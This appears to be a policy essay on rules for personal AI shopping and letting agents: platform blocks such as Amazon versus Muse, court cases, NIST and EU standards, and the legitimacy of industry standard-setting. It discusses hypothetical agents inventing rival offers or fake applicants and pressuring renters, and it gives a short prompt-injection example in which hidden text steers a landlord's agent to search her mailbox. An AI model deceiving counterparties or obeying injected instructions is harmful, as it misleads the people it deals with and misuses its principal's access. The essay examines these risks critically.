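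Users have reason to vote on the format of a mandate, even though it is technical, because it determines what the parties can prove in a dispute. Suppose Dana's agent misreads a map and pays £250 to reserve a flat near the wrong hospital. Her mandate says "near the hospital" and has a valid signature. The landlord can use it to show that Dana authorised a deposit, but Dana needs the agent's log to show that it made a mistake. A standard that requires the mandate to be kept but not the log would help the landlord keep the £250, and a tenants' representative would probably have noticed this sooner than a card network.

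### Shops that decline agents by accident

Existing payment rules can also keep agents out, even if a shop doesn't object to them. According to The Paypers' *Sardine launches Know Your Human protocol for AI agents*, most shopping agents use cloud browsers, so their orders come from data centres and resemble those of malicious bots. Fraud-detection software then declines them. The account comes from Sardine, which sells a remedy, but the mechanism is plausible.

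Cloud agents may also make it harder for shops to win payment disputes, because they hide the customer's own device. Under one Visa rule, a shop can defeat a customer's complaint by showing that the same device or internet address appeared in two earlier purchases, made 120 to 365 days before. Under a Mastercard programme, shops also need device and address data to avoid bearing the cost of a dispute. Visa also monitors how many fraud reports and disputes each shop receives, and a single order can count as both if the customer says an agent placed it without permission.

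An invented example shows why a shop might then refuse all agents. Suppose it buys coats for £72 and sells them for £80. It earns £8 on an ordinary sale and loses £72 when a customer keeps the coat and wins a dispute. If agents place 100 orders and ten end that way, the £720 profit on the other 90 cancels the £720 loss. If eleven do, the shop would have done better to turn away all 100 customers, including the 89 who paid without complaint. Penalties from the card network would make refusal worthwhile with fewer lost disputes.

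Sardine's remedy is for agents to give the shop the customer's device identifier and internet address, and sometimes an email address and phone number. This could get more honest orders accepted, but customers would have to give shops more information. A signed mandate might give the shop similar protection with less data, if the card networks accepted it as evidence. So the networks' dispute rules could affect how agents behave at least as much as the new protocols do.

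### Amazon blocks Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and Amazon blocked it twelve days later. Customers who tried to shop on Amazon through Muse saw a message saying that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to keep Muse off Amazon's website and that Meta had refused.

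According to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*, Amazon said it blocked Muse because Meta had not told it that the agent would use the store, and because the agent did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Muse could also reach account pages and order histories when a customer asked it to. Amazon described Muse as an undisclosed third party moving through its customers' accounts, and contrasted it with food delivery apps, which usually have agreements with the restaurants they serve.

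Meta's answer addresses the risk of a leak, but not why Muse should shop on Amazon without identifying itself as an agent. Meta's launch announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, says that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. A second AI system, Sentinel, must also approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. These are reasonable protections against a leak.

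Critics of such blocks suspect that companies also want to protect their own position. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying. Amazon earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and much of that depends on people looking at sponsored products. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle ignores the sponsored ones. Amazon also has its own shopping agent, and it has moved to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

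Amazon's treatment of other shops makes its position look less principled, but not simply hypocritical. Buy for Me identifies itself on other companies' websites, as Amazon wants Muse to do, and brands can opt out. But it includes brands by default, even if they have never heard of it, whereas Amazon wants agents to get its agreement first.

A shop may sincerely worry about an outside agent accessing its customers' accounts and also be pleased that its security policy keeps out a competitor. Whatever the motive, the block is a rule. Anyone who wants Muse to compare prices across the largest shops now has to check Amazon's prices themselves or use Amazon's agent, and Amazon has an interest in where they buy.

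### The lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon had already sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser could shop for its users. In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It lost the injunction on 4 August, when the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that under federal anti-hacking law the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. On 10 September, the court declined to rehear the case. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* describes the case as dismissed, but The Paypers, in a more detailed account, reports that claims about contracts and terms of service remained open.

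The ruling helps agents without guaranteeing them access. If the user is the one visiting, the agent's provider is not hacking merely because the shop objects. The shop may still block the agent by technical means or argue that the customer broke a contract, which is the argument Amazon's message to Muse users relies on.

Pattison and colleagues wrote in July, when courts seemed to be moving towards a rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the website. The August ruling makes such a rule less likely under the anti-hacking law, but their broader account of American law still explains why companies can refuse agents so easily. Courts have upheld terms of service that ban automated visits. In one older case, a court stopped a company whose software produced about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, treating it as interference with eBay's property. Competition law offers agents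 little help, because a company generally has no duty to assist its competitors.

### JPMorgan Chase and the case of the bank

In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents, including Muse and Instinct, from directly accessing customer accounts. Help Net Security reported the block but not the bank's reasons. A bank has stronger grounds for caution than a shop does, because money sent to a fraudster may be gone within minutes, whereas a customer can return a mistaken purchase.

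This danger justifies restrictions, though not necessarily a complete ban. Mercury faces the same danger, but it lets agents read balances and puts transfers through an approval policy. JPMorgan Chase has far more customers, and many of them may be easier to deceive than the businesses that use Mercury, but it could still offer read-only access. An agent could then warn a customer about an unexpected charge, which a complete ban prevents, without being able to move money.

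Blocking agents can also hurt the company that does it. Help Net Security argues that companies less well known than Amazon or JPMorgan Chase may lose customers to competitors that accept agents, though this argument accompanies the launch of a product for accepting them. TechCentral.ie points out that few people shop through agents yet, so Amazon probably loses little. The loss also depends on how easily customers can switch, and changing banks is harder than buying a kettle from another shop.

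### Three principles for access

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles, which they call delegation, transparency and proportional restriction, to replace a system in which each company admits or blocks agents as it likes. One contributor works at an AI company and two others co-wrote the paper that argues for agent advocates, so Pattison and colleagues are not a neutral source on whether agents should have access.

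Delegation means that someone who is entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent. Dana may search the lettings website herself, so the company would need a strong reason to stop her agent from doing it for her. On this view, the agent relies on her right to use the site, not one of its own, much like the browser she has chosen. A company may reasonably stop her from lending a paid account to Piotr, because he might otherwise buy one, but that reason does not apply to her agent, which would never have bought an account.

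That answer overlooks the agent's provider. Meta plans to take a cut of Muse's transactions, so it would profit from access to shops that it doesn't pay to run. Pattison and colleagues do insist that an agent keep to its user's purposes, and they would treat also collecting training data for its provider as a violation. A commission is different because it can be part of a service the user wants.

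A harder problem is deciding what a user is entitled to. Amazon's customers accepted conditions that exclude unauthorised agents, so Amazon can argue they never had a right to shop through one. If a company's terms can remove the entitlement, the principle protects nobody. If they can't, the principle creates a new right against companies, which someone has to enact. Pattison and colleagues accept this and say they want to change the law rather than rely on existing cases.

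For transparency, companies would disclose which agents they block and why, and agents would identify themselves and show that a user had authorised them. On websites that Dana could browse anonymously, her agent could prove that someone had authorised it without naming her. It matters that companies disclose blocks because a hidden block can look like an ordinary result. If Dana's agent reports that it found no flats under £1,450, she can't tell whether none exist or the website hid them from agents. Pattison and colleagues think American regulators could already treat some silent blocking as deceptive.

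An agent that identifies itself is also easier to block. Muse broke Amazon's rule by not identifying itself, but its users would have been no better off if it had identified itself and Amazon had then turned it away. Providers therefore have little reason to identify their agents until companies commit to admitting agents that do so. Identification could also let a landlord recognise an agent that usually concedes early. A rule that requires agents to identify themselves should therefore bar companies from using that information to set prices.

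Under proportional restriction, companies could limit agents only as much as necessary to prevent specific harms. Pattison and colleagues borrow a three-part test from constitutional law. A restriction must help prevent the harm, it must be the mildest measure that would work, and it must not do more harm than good. Acceptable reasons include preventing fraud, server overload and conduct that would be illegal for the user, and protecting other people's privacy. Protecting a company from competition is not an acceptable reason, nor is a purely speculative danger.

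The test gives a fairly clear answer in some cases. In March 2026, an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and writing new pages, and volunteers flagged and banned it. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the people who check Wikipedia's pages. In the restaurant case, Resy could have reduced the load by limiting how often the investor's agent sent requests, without cancelling all his reservations.

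Amazon's block partly passes the test. Requiring Muse to identify itself serves a real purpose, because Amazon can't properly investigate a suspicious order without knowing what placed it. But Amazon seems to have had a milder option than a block. SC Media reports that Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their requests, so Amazon could have admitted Muse on that condition and kept it away from order histories. However, TechCentral.ie reports that Amazon doesn't allow any outside agents into its store. If so, identifying itself would not have helped Muse, and Amazon would need another reason for its block to pass the test.

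Advertising is the hardest reason to judge. Pattison and colleagues suggest that lost advertising revenue may not justify a block, because people may already use software that removes advertisements. That comparison is weaker for a small website than for Amazon. A small review website may have no money to write new reviews if agents read all its existing ones and no human sees its advertisements. Pattison and colleagues recognise this danger and note that agents could make small payments for what they read, since an agent can decide whether an article is worth two pence without bothering its user. The principle would allow restrictions that cover a website's real costs while such payments develop.

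Traffic is another worry. Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may produce 20 times as much traffic as a person. But most of the load still comes from other software. By one estimate based on websites that Cloudflare protects, programs collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents acting for users. A website that can tell the two apart could block the programs collecting training data and charge or limit the agents. This is a good argument for identification, even if companies sometimes misuse it.

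The three principles leave open who would apply them. A company will rarely find its own restrictions excessive. Suppose the company with 5,000 flats blocks Dana's agent because Piotr's agent once booked viewings under false names. It could instead have verified each applicant's identity and limited the number of bookings, but it also benefits if renters find it harder to compare rents. Dana would need someone outside the company to review the decision, and neither a protocol nor a card network provides a reviewer.

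### What company rules do well, and whom they miss

Companies are good at settling questions where almost everyone benefits from having the same answer. It hardly matters to Dana whether a file is called poppy.json or something else, as long as her agent can find it. Companies also have the engineers and live services to test a draft, which is partly why Poppy reached version 1.0 in weeks. A legislature would probably have taken much longer to specify a sign-in procedure, and might have chosen a worse one.

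They also do well when a company and its customer both want a limit. Neither Dana nor her landlord wants a faulty agent to change her bank details, so both welcome narrow permissions and a way to withdraw them. Companies can use the same tools to protect some third parties. A landlord could require one verified account per applicant and cap bookings at three, which would leave more evening slots for other people.

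These protections depend on the landlord wanting them. A company has a reason to stop renters' agents from lying to it, and it could ban invented offers in its terms of use. It has less reason to stop its own agent from pressuring renters. Version 1.0 of Poppy expands companies' ability to give visiting agents guidance, which could usefully explain how to apply for a flat or could suggest showing Dana the most expensive ones first. Besides the protocol, her agent needs a duty of loyalty to know when to ignore that guidance.

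Some people have no part in these arrangements. Ms Hale, who lets out one flat, may have to accept whatever rules her letting website chooses. The neighbours are even less involved. Piotr's agent can have the right permissions, a recognised identity and a valid mandate for the deposit when it negotiates the holiday-let clause, and the neighbours may still find out only when guests arrive.

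## Rules that governments and formal standards bodies set

Public rules can apply to people who have no say in a company's protocol or terms of use. They bind Ms Hale whichever letting website she uses, and they can protect neighbours who have never heard of Piotr's agent.

General laws, such as those against fraud, already bind the people and companies behind personal agents. Some governments have also written guidance specifically for agents. Formal standards bodies write technical specifications, which a law can cite instead of setting out every detail.

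### Ordinary law and the bidding for the flat

If Ms Hale's flat is in England, some of the bidding between Dana and Piotr would now be illegal. Since 1 May 2026, the Renters' Rights Act has required landlords to advertise a specific rent and banned them from inviting or accepting a higher one. Ms Hale advertised £1,400, so Piotr's agent cannot win the flat by offering just above £1,450. Either renter would pay £1,400, and she has to choose between them on other grounds. The Act binds the landlord however an offer arrives, so it covers offers from AI agents without mentioning AI. But if Ms Hale lets her own agent accept offers while she sleeps, its instructions need to include the rule.

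In English law, a false statement can count as fraud under the Fraud Act 2006 even if it goes to a system that responds without human involvement. Dana therefore couldn't excuse an invented offer because only Ms Hale's agent read it. However, the offence requires dishonesty and knowledge that the statement is, or might be, untrue. If Dana asked only for a cheap flat and her agent invented the offer by itself, she probably committed no fraud. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people often got false reports in a similar way, by setting a dial towards profit.

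Consumer law protects people from businesses, but not the reverse. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 both prohibit businesses from misleading or unfairly pressuring consumers. The company with 5,000 flats would break these rules if its agent invented another applicant to hurry Dana. The rules don't restrict Dana's agent, because she is not a business, and they don't apply between her and Piotr. EU law also gives consumers 14 days to cancel many online purchases, but not home rentals, so a cooling-off period for Dana would need a new law.

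A business can't usually avoid responsibility by blaming its software. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for its website's chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the argument and awarded him damages. In its March 2026 guidance on AI agents, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority similarly treated a business as responsible for its agent's dealings with customers, much as it is for an employee's.

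### When an agent's promise binds its principal

Suppose Dana's agent accepts a flat at £1,380 a month while she is asleep. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts commercial laws for countries to adopt, addressed this kind of question in its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Its main rules are roughly these:

1. A contract is not invalid merely because an automated system made it and no person reviewed it.
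2. If the parties have agreed how to decide whose act something was, that agreement applies.
3. Otherwise, the act belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.
4. The other party can't rely on an act that this person could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew, or should have known, that the person didn't expect it.

Under these rules, Dana has agreed to pay £1,380. The fourth rule protects people from glaring errors, but not from most bad bargains. If her agent misplaced a decimal point and offered £13,800, the landlord should have realised something was wrong and couldn't hold her to it. But if the agent misread a map and took a flat near the wrong hospital at a normal rent, the landlord would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and Dana would be bound by the agreement.

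The law of mistake in contracts is harder to apply when both sides use software, because someone has to decide what a party "knew". Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold currency at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The court held that the exchange had no right to reverse them. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known and found that he hadn't expected other traders to deal by mistake. This approach suits a program that follows fixed steps, but it is harder to apply to a language model because its developers can't predict how it will respond to every strange offer.

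US and Chinese law both hold people to contracts that their software makes. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, binds parties to contracts made by the automated systems they use. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI also make companies that offer it to the public responsible for the content their systems produce.

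The European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers and scholars, has proposed more protection for consumers in its 2025 model rules on digital assistants. An assistant's acts would still count as the consumer's own, but the supplier would have to let the consumer switch the assistant off and review a contract before the assistant agrees to it. Dana could let hers buy train tickets automatically and still insist on reading a lease. She can't rely on these rules unless legislators adopt them.

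### Appointing an agent to deal with a bank

US law comes close to letting a consumer appoint an AI agent to collect bank data. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 entitles consumers to their own financial data and defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative acting for an individual, but the definition doesn't mention software. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule allowing consumers to authorise a third party, such as an AI agent's provider, to collect this data.

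The bureau reopened that rule in August 2025. It asked, among other things, who counts as a representative and whether a representative must owe the consumer fiduciary duties. In October, a federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule while it reconsidered. A customer whom JPMorgan Chase prevents from using Muse therefore can't rely on the 2024 rule alone. If regulators required representatives to be fiduciaries, agent providers would have to accept a duty of loyalty in return for access. Even then, access to data would not entitle an agent to move money.

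### The US initiative on agent standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that develops technical standards and guidance but doesn't regulate AI companies. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out NIST's plans to support industry-led standards, encourage open-source protocols and fund research into agents' security and identity. NIST wants agents to "function securely on behalf of" their users, but the announcement doesn't discuss how agents should treat anyone else. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the project's page, adds that the agency's security tests should help consumers compare agents.

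Most of NIST's work on agents so far concerns identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how a company could link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them, limit the agent's access and keep a record that nobody can secretly alter. They planned to start with companies' own agents and leave individuals' agents, and outside agents from untrusted sources, for later. Dana's agent is in both postponed groups because she is an individual and her agent comes from outside the landlord's systems.

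@IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that in August NIST warned about shared passwords and approval fatigue, problems that personal agents share with those in companies. One way to reduce approval requests is a "flight plan", a range of actions that the user approves in advance. Dana could allow three viewing requests a day for flats under £1,450, and the system would stop her agent from doing anything else. How to tell a person from an agent in consumer settings remains unsolved.

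On 27 October, NIST published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three colleagues (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles cover consumers' agents as well as companies' and drew on more than 600 responses to the February paper. Under the principles, each agent should have its own identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise.

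The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. This helps against "confused deputy" attacks, in which someone tricks a program into misusing access that the attacker lacks. Suppose hidden text in Dana's application instructs Ms Hale's agent to search her mailbox for the lowest rent she would accept. Even if the model follows the instruction, a separate access system can block the search, because reading applications doesn't require access to the mailbox.

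The same system would let through an invented rival offer, though its records could help Ms Hale prove later who lied to her.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles, and it hasn't yet published a practice guide with worked examples. The principles aren't binding, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what buyers demand from suppliers, so a provider could find them hard to ignore. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST and two US security agencies have also issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents evade their operators' controls. Those practices cover training and testing by AI developers, not dealings between customers.

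NIST mostly builds on standards that other bodies have written, such as OAuth, which comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and lets an app have limited access to an account without the password. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists other bodies working on AI, such as ISO, IEEE and the OpenID Foundation. Flanagan finds less direct duplication between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) than people might expect. The work she describes includes identity, permission and how agents find services, though she doesn't claim to map all of it.

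### Singapore's framework for companies

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version dates from May and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It is aimed at organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

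IMDA wants organisations to limit an agent's powers before deploying it, make particular people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. It distinguishes the actions an agent can take from its freedom to choose among them. A letting company's agent that can sign leases has a wider range of actions than one that can only answer questions, but it has little autonomy if it must follow a detailed procedure before signing. The company could let the agent answer questions freely and require an employee to approve every lease.

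IMDA recommends monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take, to catch employees who approve an agent's work without checking it. For example, a reviewer who approved 200 leases in ten minutes would spend an average of three seconds on each.

These measures could protect renters from a company's mistakes, but they offer less protection from its deliberate choices. A well-supervised agent can still pressure Dana if its supervisor approves. The latest version adds risks from several agents interacting, but the multi-agent designs it explains involve agents that work together on a task, for instance with one supervising the rest, whereas Dana's agent and the company's agent have opposing tasks.

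*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) describes Singapore's framework as apparently the only formal one dedicated to agentic AI. NIST's October principles have since weakened that claim, although they cover the narrower subject of identity and access.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it doesn't define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act regulates AI systems whatever their design, and that agents easily meet its definition of an AI system. An agent can also fall under two sets of duties. If a start-up builds a flat-hunting agent on OpenAI's model, OpenAI has duties for the model and the start-up has duties for the agent. Someone who uses the agent for private purposes has no duties under the Act.

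The Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with one, unless it is obvious. It also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort someone's behaviour and cause significant harm. An invented offer that costs Ms Hale £30 a month may not cause enough harm for the ban to apply. The ban is also a poor fit for an instruction hidden from her and aimed at her software, because the Act concerns the behaviour of people.

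The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which it lists by purpose. These include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, as Nannini and colleagues point out. Negotiating a rent isn't on the list, but a company that uses an agent to assess Dana's creditworthiness could be covered. High-risk systems need risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

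Technical standards will supply much of the detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing "harmonised standards" at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Companies may comply in other ways, but they must then show that their method meets the requirement.

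Nannini and colleagues studied the draft standards as they stood in January 2026. A standard on quality management had just completed its public consultation, while those on risk, oversight and cybersecurity were still confidential. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026. The paper also cites The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded in a report that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents by early 2026.

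Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents can't currently comply with the Act if their behaviour changes after launch in ways that can't be traced. They advise providers to start by listing an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A provider that did this thoroughly for Piotr's agent might identify the neighbours as affected, but listing them wouldn't inform them about the holiday lets.

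Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, affects which agents people can use by requiring the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors. In January 2026, the Commission began specifying how Google must give other companies' AI services access to the Android features that its own Gemini uses. This could help a rival assistant work properly on Dana's phone. But the duty wouldn't oblige Amazon to let Muse into its shop, because it covers only access to operating systems and virtual assistants.

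### What the rules mostly cover

| Instrument | Main requirements | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's ten principles | Separate identity, limited access and secure records | Nobody | Published in October 2026, with a practice guide to follow |
| Singapore's framework | Limited powers, accountable people, testing and informed users | Nobody directly, but it addresses organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary, current version from May 2026 |
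| EU AI Act | Disclosure of AI, no harmful manipulation, and further duties for high-risk uses | Providers and professional users | In force, with high-risk duties postponed |
| EU and UK consumer law | No misleading or aggressive practices | Businesses that deal with consumers | In force |
| China's E-Commerce Law | Contracts made by automated systems bind their users | Parties to online trade | In force since 2019 |
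| UNCITRAL's model law | Rules on whose act an automated contract is | Nobody until a country enacts it | Adopted in 2024 |
| European Law Institute's model rules | A way to switch off the assistant and review contracts | Nobody | Proposed in 2025 |

The instruments written for agents mostly concern identity, security and oversight. Companies, their customers and governments all want agents that resist hijacking, and engineers can test whether a token expires or a log resists tampering. Fair dealing between agents whose principals compete is harder to test, and one side often gains from being unfair. None of the instruments in the table clearly requires Piotr's agent to release the ten viewings he no longer wants or to tell the neighbours about the holiday lets.

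It may be sensible to leave lying by agents to general law, since lying to a landlord is wrong whether or not an agent does it. But fraud law depends on what a person knew, and consumer law doesn't cover renters who mislead landlords or each other. Both also mostly apply after the harm is done.

England's ban on rental bidding suggests how general law and a standard could work together. Parliament decided what is fair, and an agent can follow that decision by comparing an offer with the advertised rent. A rule against "unfair bargaining" would be much harder to build into an agent.

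### One tenancy in three jurisdictions

Suppose Dana lives in Dublin and has accepted a job at a hospital in Manchester. She looks for a flat through an AI agent from a Californian provider, whose terms specify Californian law. Her agent negotiates with the agent of an English company that owns 5,000 flats in England.

| Event | Rules that mainly apply |
|---|---|
| The provider offers Dana its agent | The EU's AI Act and data protection law, because the provider serves people in the EU |
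| The provider hides a commission from her | Irish consumer law, which protects her despite the choice of Californian law |
| The company's agent invents another applicant | UK consumer law, and possibly Irish law if the company advertises to people in Ireland |
| The company's agent assesses her creditworthiness | UK data protection law, and perhaps the AI Act's high-risk duties once they start |
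| Her agent invents a rival offer | English law on misrepresentation and fraud |
| Her agent accepts a flat at £1,380 | English contract and housing law, because the flat is in England |

Some of these answers depend on the facts. The AI Act can apply to companies outside the EU when people use their systems' output inside it, but it is unclear whether it would cover a credit score that an English company uses in Manchester just because Dana was in Dublin. A tenancy usually falls under the law of the place where the property is. The parties can choose another country's law for some purposes, but English housing legislation would still protect the tenant of a home in England.

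The division can leave Dana with a lease she doesn't want and no compensation. If her agent misreads the map and takes a flat an hour from the hospital, English law determines whether the lease binds her. It probably does, because the company had no reason to suspect a mistake. Whether the provider must compensate her depends on her contract with it, though Irish law limits how much responsibility the provider's terms can exclude. The EU's revised product liability rules, which countries had to apply by 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not an unwanted lease.

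The company has a similar problem if Dana's agent invents a rival offer without being asked. If the company finds out, it might be able to cancel the tenancy or claim damages for misrepresentation. But Dana may not have committed fraud, NIST's principles don't bind the Californian provider, and the AI Act doesn't clearly require the provider to build an agent that refuses to tell such a lie.

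## What would make a negotiated standard legitimate

Suppose ten providers of personal agents, two card networks and the company with 5,000 flats form a council to write the missing rules. After a year of talks, it publishes a standard for lettings. Agents may not invent rival offers and must release viewings their principals no longer want, but they don't have to tell neighbours about holiday lets. The big letting websites then refuse any agent that doesn't comply. These rules may be fairly good, but Ms Hale, Dana and the neighbours could all ask what entitles the council to make them.

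*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes between an institution having the right to rule and people widely believing that it does. The first meaning of legitimacy matters here. A legitimate rule-setter has the standing to make rules that the people affected have reason to accept, even when they dislike a particular rule. For example, someone who joined a club and agreed to its rules has a reason to follow one she considers silly.

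Neither compliance nor popularity proves that a standard is legitimate. Ms Hale will obey the council because she can't advertise her flat otherwise, and she would obey a cartel for the same reason. Most renters might welcome a rule that let agents lie about unpaid rent, but landlords would still have good grounds to reject it. Opinion can also change quickly. *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) reports that average trust in the EU fell from 57% in September 2007 to 33% at the end of 2012, during the financial crisis, but that fall doesn't settle whether the EU had lost any right to make rules. Expertise isn't enough either, since an engineer may know best how long a sign-in token should last and have no standing to decide how much noise the neighbours must put up with.

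Buchanan and Keohane also separate legitimacy from justice. People disagree about what justice requires. If only perfectly just institutions could make rules, none would get enough support to function, including those that might make the world fairer. Piotr can think the council is too soft on landlords and still have reason to follow its rules while he campaigns to change them.

Legitimacy is hardly an issue for some rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. Once everyone drives on the left, each driver has a selfish reason to do the same, and few people care which side it is. A rule on whether neighbours get notice of holiday lets is different, because one answer helps Piotr and the other helps the family downstairs.

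### Participation, procedure and results

Much of the research on where legitimacy comes from concerns the European Union. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation and from governments that respond to what they want, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that work. These correspond to Abraham Lincoln's government "by the people" and "for the people". *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between and which Schmidt describes as governing with the people. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) judges that process by whether it is accountable, transparent, inclusive and open.

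The council would gain output legitimacy if invented offers disappeared and more evening viewings became available. It would gain some throughput legitimacy by publishing its drafts and answering comments. But it would have very little input legitimacy, because renters, small landlords and neighbours chose none of its members.

According to Schmidt and Wood, scholars often assume that input and output can compensate for each other. Good results may make up for a lack of participation, and people may forgive the poor results of a policy they approved. Good procedure can't replace either, although bad procedure can undermine both. So the council couldn't make up for excluding the neighbours by publishing detailed minutes. Schmidt and Wood also warn that the procedural criteria can conflict. An open consultation on lettings might attract forty property companies and one tenants' group, so the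 council would hear from more people but get a more one-sided picture.

Scharpf calls legitimacy relational rather than a fixed property of a policy or political system. The council could therefore be legitimate to the providers, which joined freely and voted, but not to the neighbours. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, similarly argues that what legitimacy requires depends partly on which communities have to accept an institution's authority. The council easily meets the requirements if those communities are only the companies that build and admit agents.

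### Tests for institutions without voters

Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), which affect people everywhere but answer to no world electorate. The standard starts with the continuing consent of democratic states. They don't think the consent of states in general is enough, because many states abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. Nor do they require a global democracy, because the institutions it would need don't exist. The standard also includes three tests, which the council would meet to different degrees.

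*Minimal moral acceptability* means that an institution must not persist in serious injustice, especially human rights violations. The council probably meets this standard. It would arguably fail if it kept its screening rules after learning that they shut out applicants with foreign names.

*Comparative benefit* means providing something people couldn't otherwise get. If Parliament could pass clearly better rules next year without much difficulty, the council would have a weaker claim to make the rules.

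*Institutional integrity* means that an institution roughly lives up to its own procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons. The council would have the same fault if it suspended a start-up's agent for inventing offers but excused its largest member's agent for doing the same.

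An institution that falls short on one test may still be legitimate if the alternatives are grim and it is able and willing to improve. Outsiders will often struggle to tell whether it meets the tests, so Buchanan and Keohane also want it to publish information, give reasons for controversial decisions and let critics challenge its goals. They compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, so the buyer can reasonably assume the worst.

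An institution's legitimacy depends partly on whom it is accountable to. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. The council could answer strictly to its thirteen members, and the neighbours might be worse off as a result. An acceptable institution must therefore let people dispute whom it answers to.

Buchanan and Keohane don't think that everyone affected by a rule must take part in making it, at least for now. Their view counts against any simple claim that a rule is illegitimate without such participation. But their standard presumes that democratic states consent, and no state consented to the council. The council therefore needs support from elsewhere, most obviously from the people it affects.

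### The claim of the people affected

The argument for giving those people a say has four steps:

1. People whom a binding rule significantly affects have a claim to be represented in making it.
2. A baseline standard for personal agents would significantly affect counterparties and outsiders as well as users.
3. Counterparties and outsiders therefore have a claim to be represented in making the standard.
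4. A body that excludes them lacks one source of legitimacy, whatever others it has.

The first premise would be too broad if it covered every decision. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a woman with four suitors, none of whom has a right to vote on her choice, even though it will change all their lives. Ms Hale likewise has no right to vote on which flat Dana rents. These are decisions about one's own life, but a standard settles in advance how agents may treat thousands of strangers.

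The word "significantly" also matters. The hotel that might lose a few guests to Piotr's flat has a much weaker claim to be represented than the family that will hear those guests at night. A claim to be represented also doesn't entitle anyone to a personal seat or a veto. One delegate could speak for people who live next to holiday lets, if they had some way to choose or replace her.

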